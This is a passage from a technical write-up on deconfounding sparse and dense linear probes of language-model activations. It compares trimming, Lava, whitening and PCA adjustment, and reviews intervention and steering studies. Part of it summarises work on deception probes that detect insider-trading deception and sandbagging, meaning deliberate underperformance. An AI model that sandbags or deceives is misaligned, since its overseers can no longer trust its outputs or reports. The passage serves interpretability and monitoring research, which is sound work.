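After the transformation, the labels are no longer 0 or 1. Return to the sports site, where 80% of the toxic comments and 20% of the harmless ones are about football. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the top singular direction identifies football perfectly, and trimming reduces its singular value to 30% of its original size. With the mean added back, the transformed labels are:

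| Comment | Original label | Transformed label |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, football | 1 | 0.79 |
| Toxic, other | 1 | 1.21 |
| Harmless, football | 0 | $-0.21$ |
| Harmless, other | 0 | 0.21 |

These numbers make sense as responses in a linear regression. A toxic comment about football gets a lower value because its topic already predicts part of the label. But a logistic model predicts the probability of a 1, and a value of 1.21 can't be a probability.

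Rounding the labels wouldn't help, because the method relies on the model being linear. In a linear regression, applying $F$ to the predictions $X\beta$ is the same as applying it to $X$ first. A logistic regression uses an S-shaped function to turn $X\beta$ into probabilities, and we can't move $F$ inside that function. *Latent confounding in high-dimensional nonlinear models* (Wang and Shah, 2025) describes a further difficulty. When the confounder is hidden, linear regression on $X$ still has a well-defined target, $\beta + b$, but in a logistic model there may be no vector $b$ for which $X(\beta+b)$ gives the right probabilities.

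If the probe doesn't need to be sparse, one can simply fit an L2-penalised logistic probe to $XG$ with the original labels and multiply the weights by $G$. With squared error, this gives exactly the same weights as transforming both the activations and the labels. With the logistic loss it is a reasonable analogue, since it penalises weight along the trimmed directions more heavily. In the numerical example, the penalty on weight along the top direction would be 100 times as large as before. Sparse probes need one of the following methods instead.

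### Squared loss

The simplest option is to treat the label as a number and use the procedure unchanged. This is reasonable because, for two classes, the least-squares weights are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages, which is the direction used by linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier. Anyone who needs probabilities can then fit a logistic curve to the probe's single score, which takes only two parameters and does not change the direction.

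The theorem of Ćevid and colleagues assumes noise that is independent of the activations, but the noise in a yes-or-no label has a variance that depends on how likely a 1 is, and therefore on the activations. A linear model can also predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. We can still compute the weights, but the proved error bound no longer strictly applies.

Squared loss also penalises a comment for scoring too far on the correct side of the boundary. This property, usually considered a flaw in a classifier, may be harmless or even useful here, because the max-margin classifier on whitened data also penalises large margins. Holstege and colleagues show that this classifier minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or above, and they cite earlier arguments that uniform margins reduce reliance on spurious features.

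### Estimating the confounders

Another option is to keep the logistic loss, estimate the hidden confounders from the activations, and include the estimates as extra columns. Ouyang, Tan and Xu (2022), in *High-Dimensional Inference for Generalized Linear Models with Hidden Confounding*, do this for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. They fit a factor model to $X$ by maximum likelihood, starting from the principal components, and compute each row's estimated factors $\hat U_i$. They then minimise the logistic loss of

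$$x_i \cdot \beta + \hat U_i \cdot \delta$$

with an L1 penalty on $\beta$ but none on $\delta$. The fit can use the factors freely, so the activation columns have less reason to stand in for them.

If we used the first few principal components as the factors and squared error as the loss, this would be exactly PCA adjustment. So it has the same weakness, that someone must choose the number of factors. Ouyang and colleagues recommend parallel analysis, which keeps the components stronger than those in comparable random data.

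Their main assumptions are these:

- The number of confounders stays fixed as the data grow, and each one affects a substantial share of the columns.
- Noise in different columns may be correlated, but only weakly.
- The activations, the confounders and the coefficients are bounded.
- The data are informative about every combination of coefficients, including the confounders' (formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix stays above a positive constant).

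The assumption about information could be a problem for probes of clear concepts. In logistic regression, a row is informative only if its label is uncertain given the activations and confounders, and a probe with near-perfect accuracy has very few such rows. If an unpenalised factor separated the classes by itself, its coefficient would grow without limit.

Under these assumptions, with $s$ nonzero coefficients, the total absolute error is of order

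$$s\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{p}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual one for sparse logistic regression. The second comes from estimating the confounders and shrinks only with more columns, much as in the linear case with more rows than columns. Ouyang and colleagues also correct the estimate for the penalty's shrinkage and derive a confidence interval for a single coefficient, which would let a researcher test whether a particular neuron matters.

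### A logistic version of Lava

Wang and Shah avoid estimating the confounders at all. They go back to the original form of Lava, with a sparse part and a dense part, and replace the squared error with the logistic loss $L$:

$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\; \Big\{ L(\beta + b) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j b_j^2 \Big\} .$$

This reduces to a problem with only $p$ unknowns, the sums $\theta_j = \beta_j + b_j$, though no longer to a lasso on transformed data. The penalty on $\theta_j$ is quadratic up to $\lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$ and linear beyond it. The sparse weight $\beta_j$ is the amount by which $\theta_j$ exceeds that threshold. Every neuron can have a small weight, which the method attributes to confounding, and it attributes only the excess to the concept.

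They prove that the error in $\beta$ shrinks at the same rate as in a sparse logistic regression without confounding. The result requires at least about as many columns as rows, a bounded number of confounders and a sparse $\beta$. Confounding can be somewhat weaker than in the original theory, because the squared smallest singular value of $\Gamma$ has to grow only at least as fast as $p^{5/6}$ instead of like $p$.

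In simulations with 2,000 rows, 500 columns and yes-or-no responses, generalised Lava mostly had smaller errors than the plain lasso. The method of Ouyang and colleagues worked well when confounding was moderate but was the worst of the three when it was weak. Wang and Shah attribute this partly to the number of factors being hard to estimate.

They also tested whether a single variable affects the response, using 4,000 rows and a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. With the lasso, which ignores the confounders, the false positive rate was 19–31%, even though there were at least ten times as many rows as columns. The rate was 5–8% with generalised Lava and 1–6% with the factor-based method, which was usually too cautious and missed more real effects.

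Keeping the dense part $b$ also makes cross-validation safer. If the prediction for held-out texts uses $\beta + b$, the dense part can account for the confounding, so absorbing it into $\beta$ improves the prediction less. Nava and colleagues predict this way in their boosting method, and the number of steps it selected was close to the best possible. They also extend the method to yes-or-no responses, where it beat ordinary boosting in most settings, though by less than with continuous responses.

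Trimming with squared loss seems like the best place to start when choosing the columns of a sparse probe, because it requires one decomposition and an ordinary lasso. Generalised Lava is more attractive when a researcher needs a logistic model, for example because one class is very rare.

### Neurons or SAE latents as columns

The columns should be neurons or SAE latents, since the concept could plausibly be sparse in either. It isn't plausibly sparse in the coordinates of the residual stream, where a ridge probe makes more sense. Neurons and SAE latents differ in how $p$ compares with $n$ and in how widely a confounder is likely to spread across the columns.

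SAE latents give very wide matrices. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents and at most 1,024 training texts, so the matrices had at least 16 columns per row with the smallest autoencoder and at least about 1,000 with the largest. They fitted an L1-penalised logistic probe to only the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference between class averages.

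To deconfound such a probe, we must apply the spectral adjustment before this screening. Otherwise, screening tends to keep the latents that the confounder affects most, and it leaves fewer columns for the confounder to spread over. In the football example, each of the 1,000 affected columns had a bias of $0.009\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is football's effect on the response. If we kept only 128 of them, the bias in each would be $0.1\,\delta/2.28 \approx 0.044\,\delta$, nearly five times as large. It is safer to transform the full matrix first, then either rank the columns by their covariance with the transformed labels or run the lasso on all of them.

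A layer has thousands of neurons, so the activation matrix has more columns than rows when there are only a few hundred labelled texts, and far more rows than columns when the probe is trained on every token of a large corpus. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years to 8,000 prompts and the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates of Llama-2-7B, which gave them about twice as many rows as columns.

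With many rows, there may be little need for a spectral method. Rohe proves that if we rescale each column by the standard error of its least-squares weight and then set all the singular values to 1, the lasso selects exactly the columns whose weights are statistically significant at some level. So we could fit ordinary least squares and keep the neurons with the most significant weights. Rohe warns that this becomes unstable when $p$ is large compared with $n$. Tokens from the same text are also far from independent, so the usual standard errors would be too small.

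Neurons seem to fit the assumption of dense confounding better than latents do, since a shift in the residual stream can change the input to every neuron in the next layer. Latents are easier to interpret, but training pushes an autoencoder to represent each attribute with as few latents as possible. If football has its own latent, the adjustment may leave that latent unchanged.

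## Does reshaping the spectrum make probes rely less on spurious cues?

No published study seems to have applied the trim transform or Lava to a language model's activations before fitting a sparse probe. The closest evidence comes from researchers who reshape the activation spectrum in other ways. Some whiten the activations before fitting a dense probe, and others delete top principal components from a concept direction or a text embedding.

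### Why penalised probes favour high-variance directions

Holstege and colleagues provide the most direct test. As the previous section explained, an L2 penalty in effect divides each squared whitened weight $v_k^2$ by the variance $\ell_k$ along its direction. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, its penalty is a hundredth as large for the same effect on the probe's score. The max-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, is also biased toward high-variance directions.

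Holstege and colleagues call this a simplicity bias and measure it by the variance of the activations along the probe's weight vector, $w^\top \Sigma_x w / w^\top w$. A bias towards high-variance directions is harmful only if spurious cues tend to lie in those directions. The rest of their argument depends on this assumption, which they take from earlier work on neural networks.

### A spurious cue on a larger scale

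Their synthetic data have a label $y = \pm 1$ and a spurious attribute $a = \pm 1$ that agrees with the label in 90% of the training rows. The first column is $y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second column is built from $a$ in the same way and then multiplied by $\gamma = 5$, so it has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the first but is five times larger in scale. The remaining $q$ columns are noise, and their squared values add up to about 400 in each row.

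We can roughly estimate what the max-margin classifier does with 1,000 rows and about 2,000 columns if we ignore the small noise in the first two columns and treat the noise vectors of different rows as perpendicular. A classifier that uses only the first column needs a weight of 1, so its squared length is 1. One that uses only the spurious column needs a weight of $1/5$, so its squared length is 0.04, but it gets the 100 exceptional rows wrong. Memorising each exception through the noise columns adds $2^2/400 = 0.01$ to the squared length, which brings the total to 1.04 for all 100.

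Using half of each cue gives a much smaller squared length. The two cue weights contribute $0.25 + 0.01$. The exceptions now have a score of zero, and pushing all 100 of them up to the margin adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.51. The shortest weight vector therefore relies on both cues and memorises the exceptions. When the cues disagree on new data, they roughly cancel, and the noise columns determine the prediction.

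In simulations, Holstege and colleagues tested the classifiers on data in which $a$ was unrelated to $y$. Ordinary logistic regression got worse as they added noise columns, because the extra columns made it easier to memorise the training data. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise columns than rows, and it still did much better than no preprocessing when there were more noise columns than rows.

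Their Theorem 1 gives the weights that the max-margin classifier approaches after whitening, when $q$ and $n$ grow together and $q/n$ approaches some $\psi > 1$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance in each cue before scaling, and $\rho$ the correlation between $y$ and $a$. Converted back to the original columns, the weights on the real and the spurious cue approach

$$w_c = \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,\big((1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2\big)} .$$

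These are the weights that least squares would give the two columns with unlimited data. The scale $\gamma$ appears only in the denominator of $w_s$, so making the spurious cue larger makes its weight proportionally smaller. The score's response to the spurious cue, relative to its response to the real one, is

$$\frac{\gamma w_s}{w_c} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2},$$

which doesn't depend on $\gamma$ at all. With the simulation's numbers it is 0.02.

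But the ratio rises to 0.33 if the correlation is 0.99, and to 0.59 if the correlation stays at 0.8 and the noise variance is 1. Whitening removes the advantage a cue gets from its scale, but not the advantage it gets from being informative about the label in the training data.

The theorem also covers the noise columns. Its limit implies that they add a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 w_c}{\psi - 1}$$

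to the score of a new example. With twice as many noise columns as rows, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the label moves the score by 0.97 in either direction. With only 1% more noise columns than rows, the standard deviation is about as large as the signal. This is the Puffer transform's old problem, and whitening without adjusted variances did perform badly in the simulations when $q$ was close to $n$.

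Trimming would avoid this problem because it never enlarges a weak direction. In this model it should also give the same benefit as whitening. Each noise column has a variance of about 0.2, so with unlimited rows a cap at the median would reduce the variance of both cues to 0.2 and leave all directions equal, as whitening does. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on real activations, whose spectrum is far less regular.

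### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

Holstege and colleagues then turned to three standard benchmarks. In each, the label is correlated with an attribute that a good classifier should ignore.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Network | Whitening's effect on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | ResNet-50 | Up 13.5 points |
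| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | ResNet-50 | Significant gain |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | A negation word | BERT | No significant change |

Worst-group accuracy is a probe's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where it performs worst. These groups can have very few training examples. Only 56 of the 1,125 waterbirds in the training set appear on land, and 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show blond men.

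For each benchmark, they fine-tuned the network on the task and then fitted an L2-penalised logistic probe to its final-layer activations. They chose the penalty on validation data with the same spurious correlation, without using labels for the spurious attribute. The gains on the two image benchmarks therefore didn't require identifying the spurious cue, and average accuracy across the groups improved on both as well.

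Standardising rescales each column to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between columns, so large principal directions can remain. On Waterbirds, whitening beat standardisation by 23.6 points, and standardising made the probe about 10 points worse than leaving the activations unchanged. People who standardise activations out of habit might want to check how it affects their probes.

On MultiNLI, whitening moved the probe towards directions with much less variance, as it did on the images, but worst-group accuracy did not improve. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words might not be a "simple" feature in their sense, and that a classifier may need them to judge entailment. Either explanation would be a problem for unsupervised adjustment of text probes, where many suspicious cues are also partly legitimate.

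Results were similar with two newer networks, a vision transformer (DINO ViT-B/16) on the image benchmarks and DeBERTa-v3-base on MultiNLI. The exception was CelebA, where standardising now did about as well as whitening.

Whitening helped less when added to methods that already target spurious correlations. Deep Feature Reweighting refits the probe on data with equal numbers from every group, and Automatic Feature Reweighting gives more weight to examples that the network got wrong. Whitening improved the worst-group accuracy of both on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to either on the other two benchmarks. NeuronTune removes columns that tend to have large values when the network makes a mistake. Whitening lowered its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. The loss is small, but it is relevant to sparse probes because NeuronTune comes closest to choosing columns as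 they do.

### From better accuracy to a better direction

All of these probes were dense. The original version of Deep Feature Reweighting used an L1 penalty, but Holstege and colleagues replaced it with L2, following later work. Rotating the activations doesn't change an L2-penalised probe's predictions, with or without whitening, so a cue confined to one column is equivalent to a cue spread over a thousand. The two are very different for a sparse probe, and spectral deconfounding is only supposed to handle the spread-out cue.

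The benchmarks also measure accuracy when a correlation changes, not how well a probe recovers a concept's direction. As in the two-direction example, a probe can do well on one and badly on the other. The networks had also been fine-tuned on data containing the spurious correlation, so their final layers may represent the cue more prominently than a general language model would.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer some evidence from language models about the assumption that spurious features have high variance. They trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activations from role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They projected the activations onto the training data's top 100 principal components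 and searched for a subset of components that transferred well, using labels from the new datasets.

On the harder insider-trading dataset, selecting about 15 components was enough to raise the AUC from 0.71 to 0.93, even though the probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. On sandbagging, selecting about 14 raised it from 0.61 to 0.83. The same number of highest-variance components did far worse on both datasets, but about as well as the selected ones on the third.

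A component's variance was a poor guide to whether it would transfer. Deleting the first few components would presumably have hurt performance on the third dataset. The search covered only the top 100 components, and a probe trained on the new data within those 100 did well on every dataset, so the top of the spectrum contained plenty of useful signal. This seems to favour trimming over PCA adjustment, since trimming leaves the top directions available to the probe.

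Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any labels from the new datasets. They had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. Probing on the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap on the harder insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing components by their meaning worked better than choosing them by size, although this result comes from one model and one training set.

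### Deleting top components

PCA adjustment has the longest history of the spectral methods in this field. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed removing the leading principal components from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. They wanted to improve embeddings in general, not to remove a particular confounder. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, object that this discards information and requires choosing the number of components for each model.

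Ono and colleagues instead whitened embeddings before applying a standard test of social bias, which compares how similar groups of words are to one another. Across 70 combinations of model and test, more than 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and the measured biases moved in both directions. This shows that conclusions about an embedding's associations can depend heavily on a few dominant directions. It doesn't show that the whitened results are right, because we don't know the true biases.

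Researchers at Anthropic now use a version of PCA adjustment on concept directions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. Each resulting vector is a difference in means, so it is an encoding direction rather than a decoding weight.

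They found that things unrelated to emotion could influence activations along these vectors. To reduce this, they collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the top principal components, taking enough to explain 50% of the variance. They then projected these components out of each emotion vector:

$$\tilde v = (I - UU^\top)\,v ,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the neutral components. For a difference in means, this gives the same vector as projecting the components out of every activation first and then averaging. It is therefore a genuine PCA adjustment, except that the components come from a separate set of texts.

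Using neutral text is a sensible precaution, because some components from the emotional stories might represent emotion, and projecting them out would remove part of the concept. But the neutral components can only capture confounders that vary in neutral text. For example, if sad stories tend to be set in hospitals and the neutral transcripts never mention hospitals, the projection will probably leave the hospital direction in place.

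Sofroniew and colleagues report that the adjustment smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. They think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

Other researchers have used the same method. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that read both text and images. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies it to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with components from only 40 neutral stories. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal settings, the correct emotion's average rank on held-out stories was 3.9 out of 23 after the projection, compared with 12 for guessing. Without the same figure for the raw vectors, we can't tell how much the projection contributed.

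Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* on two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed vectors for eight emotions and took the components from 12,810 neutral texts. For distinguishing each emotion from the other seven, the projection raised the average AUC from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger.

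The vectors also became much more similar to a sentiment direction. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the negative emotions from the average of the positive ones, and compared the result with a direction computed from tweets labelled by sentiment. In the smaller model, the cosine similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.72. In steering tests, adding the adjusted vector to the activations changed the model's preference for the answer "positive" about three and a half times as much as adding the raw one, and nearly as much as adding the sentiment direction.

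These gains are large, but it isn't clear that they come from removing a confounder. At the layers studied, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text (99.74% in the smaller model), so the 50% rule removed only one direction. If emotional texts vary in a similar way, chance differences between class averages would be about 20 times larger along that direction than along all the others combined ($\sqrt{0.9974/0.0026} \approx 20$). Removing that direction would then greatly improve a difference in means even if the direction had nothing to do with emotion.

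However, the adjustment did not help when Khan and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes to predict a tweet's sentiment from its scores along the eight emotion vectors. Accuracy fell from 88.7% with the raw vectors to 88.0% with the adjusted ones in the smaller model, and from 90.7% to 90.1% in the larger. This is probably because a regression on eight scores can cancel one shared disturbance by itself, much as the weights $(1,-1)$ did in the example from Haufe and colleagues. A difference in means cannot do this, so it can benefit more from the adjustment.

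The researchers in these studies did not know in advance what the confounder was. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) did know in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, but their adjustment did not use that knowledge. They studied embeddings of whole documents, which can reflect a text's language or source more than its content. One collection contains Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian. With the raw embeddings from the model E5-small, a text's counterpart in another language was among its ten nearest neighbours only 49% of the time. Removing the top principal component raised this to 90%, and removing the top two raised it to 97%.

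A linear classifier could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.91 after the first component was removed, and 0.63 after the second. So comparisons between documents can improve a lot even when the classifier can still detect the confounder. Removing more components wasn't better, and with 22 or 23 removed, the success rate fell back to 88%.

The same adjustment can also have no effect. Another collection draws texts about US Supreme Court cases from three sources. In the embedding model E5-small, the top two components captured 87% of the directions that linearly identify the source, and removing only the first improved retrieval from 63% to 72%. In MiniLM, another embedding model, the top two captured only 27%, and removing the first left retrieval at 70% and made the source no harder to identify. The texts and the confounder were the same, so the model also affects whether the top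 components contain the confounder.

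## Does the model use the directions that adjusted probes find?

A probe can predict a label from directions that barely affect what the network does next. The standard check is to change an activation along the probe's direction, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes as expected for that concept. This only works when the concept has a known effect on the output. Birth year is a convenient concept to test because the model can be prompted to output it.

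### Swapping one component

Take two prompts, a base prompt about someone born in the 1920s and a source prompt about someone born in the 1980s. Run the model on the base prompt, but replace its activation's component along a unit vector $v$ with the component from the source prompt:

$$a_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}}\big)\, v .$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. If the model gets the birth year from $v$, its answer should move from the twenties towards the eighties. Each new component comes from a real prompt, which lowers the risk of pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.

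Emneby and colleagues score a direction by its intervention loss, the average squared gap between the model's answer after a swap and the source's true decade. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) trains a direction on this same loss, starting from a random unit vector and adjusting it by gradient descent. DAS doesn't train the vector to predict the label from the activations, so it gives a reference point for probes, which are trained only to predict the label.

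### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Consider a probe for a numerical target, in the basis of the principal components. Let $z_j$ be row $j$'s coordinate along one component and $f_j$ the target, both with average zero. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated in the data, so the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each component:

$$\min_w \; \sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

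Setting the derivative to zero and dividing through by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the sample covariance between the component and the target, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along the component. Least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.

If a component is unrelated to the target, their sample covariance is still typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Least squares divides this by $\sigma_v^2$, so the weight grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. With ridge, the divisor can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight goes to zero instead.

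With 8,000 rows and a target of variance 1, least squares typically gives a component unrelated to the target a weight of 0.08 if the component's variance is 0.02, and 0.006 if its variance is 4. A ridge penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ shrinks these weights to about 0.001 and 0.004, so the low-variance component now has the smaller weight. Activations can have thousands of low-variance components, and together the noise in their weights can make up most of a least-squares probe.

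### A small transformer and Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions in two settings. The first is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the belief state, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. They used a four-layer transformer with 64 coordinates, already trained on this process.

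They computed the exact belief state for every sequence of one to eight symbols and fitted probes to predict it, weighting each sequence by its probability, so the fit had no sampling noise. To test a probe, they shifted the activation just enough to move the probe's reading to a chosen belief, then compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that belief.

The second setting is Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19". The probes predicted the birth year from the 4,096 activations in layer 8 at the last token of the name. The model's answer was its expected decade, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probability it gave each one.

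In both settings, they fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. DAS learned a plane for the belief states and a single direction for birth year.

| Setting | Method | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
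| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicts best in both settings, but intervening along its direction hardly changes the network's output in either. For birth year, its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as the loss with no intervention. Judging by the square root of the loss, the model's answer misses the source's decade by about 3.7 decades with the least-squares direction, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best single direction gives only partial control over the answer.

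Most of Llama's components look like noise, since 3,976 of the 4,096 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Components that have no effect individually might still affect the output together, so Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction that changed the output. The search wasn't exhaustive, because those components accounted for only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

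Testing on new data would have exposed the problem on Llama. With a fifth of the prompts held out, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But on held-out sequences from the hidden Markov model, least squares still predicted about ten times better than ridge, even though it was inert. Accuracy on new data therefore can't replace the intervention test, and Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by intervention loss.

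"Spectral deconfounding of sparse probes on model activations" notes that its experiments cover one language model and that its theory covers numerical targets, whereas most probes are logistic. It also notes that the derivation shows least squares is prone to pick up inert directions, but doesn't show that ridge finds the directions the network uses, or that those directions have high variance.

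The swaps also make low-variance directions look as if they have no effect, almost by construction. Two people's activations differ very little along a direction with a variance of 0.02, so a swap along the least-squares direction is typically about 13 times smaller than one along the ridge direction. This is a fair test of whether the model's ordinary variation along that direction matters, but it doesn't show what a larger change would do.

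### Robust reading and effective steering

These results seem to conflict with the gains from whitening. Whitening raises the relative weight of low-variance directions, and with squared error, a ridge probe on whitened activations has exactly the same direction as a least-squares probe. So the adjustment that made Holstege and colleagues' probes more robust produces a direction that has no effect in the birth-year experiment.

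Part of the difference is in the methods. Holstege and colleagues used logistic probes with adjusted variances and did not intervene on the networks.

But the two tests also favor different vectors. In the two-column example from Haufe and colleagues, where $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, the best weights for reading the signal $s$ are $(1,-1)$, while the signal moves activations along $(1,0)$. A push along $(1,-1)$ works well if the later layers also compute $x_1 - x_2$. If they use only $x_1$, half of each swap has no effect because it changes $x_2$. A probe can therefore read a signal very well with weights that differ from the ones the network uses.

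Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering directly. They computed a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes. With a small $\lambda$, the direction discounts variation within the classes, much as least squares does. With a large $\lambda$, it approaches the difference in means.

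The experiments tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, activations were pushed along each direction until the push had the same average effect on the model's predictions for neutral sentences. A direction along which activations vary little therefore couldn't fail just because the push was small.

Reading worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per coordinate, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. Directions nearer the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction with $\lambda$ at the average variance had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference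 in means.

The best direction for reading sentiment steered the model about as well as the difference in means, and some intermediate directions steered it 27–56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts. The truthfulness directions came from the same dataset used to test them, so they may partly fit that dataset.

The findings may be compatible, because an adjustment that lets a probe cancel nuisance variation can improve its predictions while making its weights a worse steering vector. The adjustment may be worthwhile for monitoring, but it isn't for someone who wants to treat the weights as the direction the model uses.

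Restricting a probe to directions that strongly affect the model's output can improve steering with only a small loss of accuracy. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used the network's derivatives to find the directions in which a small push changes the output most, then restricted linear probes to the top 128 for each concept. Across 50 concepts, median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering scores improved by 17% in Llama, 118% in Gemma, and amounts in between in two other models. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference in means.

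Shafran and Geva also found that the directions that best promote a concept change from one context to another. The median cosine similarity between directions from different contexts was low in most of the models, so no single vector will work equally well in every context. A spectral adjustment is also limited because it uses only the activations, not information about what later layers do with them.

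### Readable directions that do not act

Several other studies from 2026 found the same gap. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places and people. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated these from real ones, yet the model often made up an answer. Pushing activations along the difference in means made the model refuse less often. A detection direction built from the model's output weights lay about 83 degrees from the direction that produced refusals.

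The gap isn't universal, since in the same model a single direction both predicted and controlled whether the model would wrap its JSON output in markdown. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction does not predict how steerable a behaviour is. For the birth-year probes, the intervention losses are therefore better evidence than the angles of 84.7 and 26.3 degrees.

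The gap can persist throughout training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fitted probes to six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random ones, and in four early cases it made the answers worse. Each intervention was a simple addition at one layer, so a more elaborate one might have more effect.

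*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction revealing an incoming carry in arithmetic was not enough to control the answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it chose the correct name less often than chance. A direction in its activations revealed whether a name had appeared before. Accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.230 as the researchers subtracted more of this direction, whereas it should have risen if the direction had caused the errors.

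The most relevant evidence for sparse probes comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who tested SAE latents. They removed 16 latents at a time from Gemma-2-9B and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing the 16 latents most aligned with a truth probe flipped 6% of the answers. Removing 16 chosen for both alignment and how strongly they fire flipped 18%, about as many as removing the whole probe direction. A large weight on a latent that rarely fires seems much like a large weight on a quiet direction, because neither contributes much to ordinary activations.

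They also found that the latents most aligned with a logistic probe depend heavily on its penalty. The top 30 latents for an unpenalised probe and for a strongly penalised one had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.07, although both probes were at least 98% accurate on their training data. So a list of a probe's most important latents may reflect the choice of penalty as much as the model.

### What this suggests for trimming

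Nobody seems to have run an intervention test on a trimmed probe, so the argument here is an inference from results for other probes.

Unlike whitening, trimming only lowers the largest singular values. In the birth-year experiment, the best ridge direction has little weight on the first principal component, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. Capping that component would probably remove little that the model uses for birth years.

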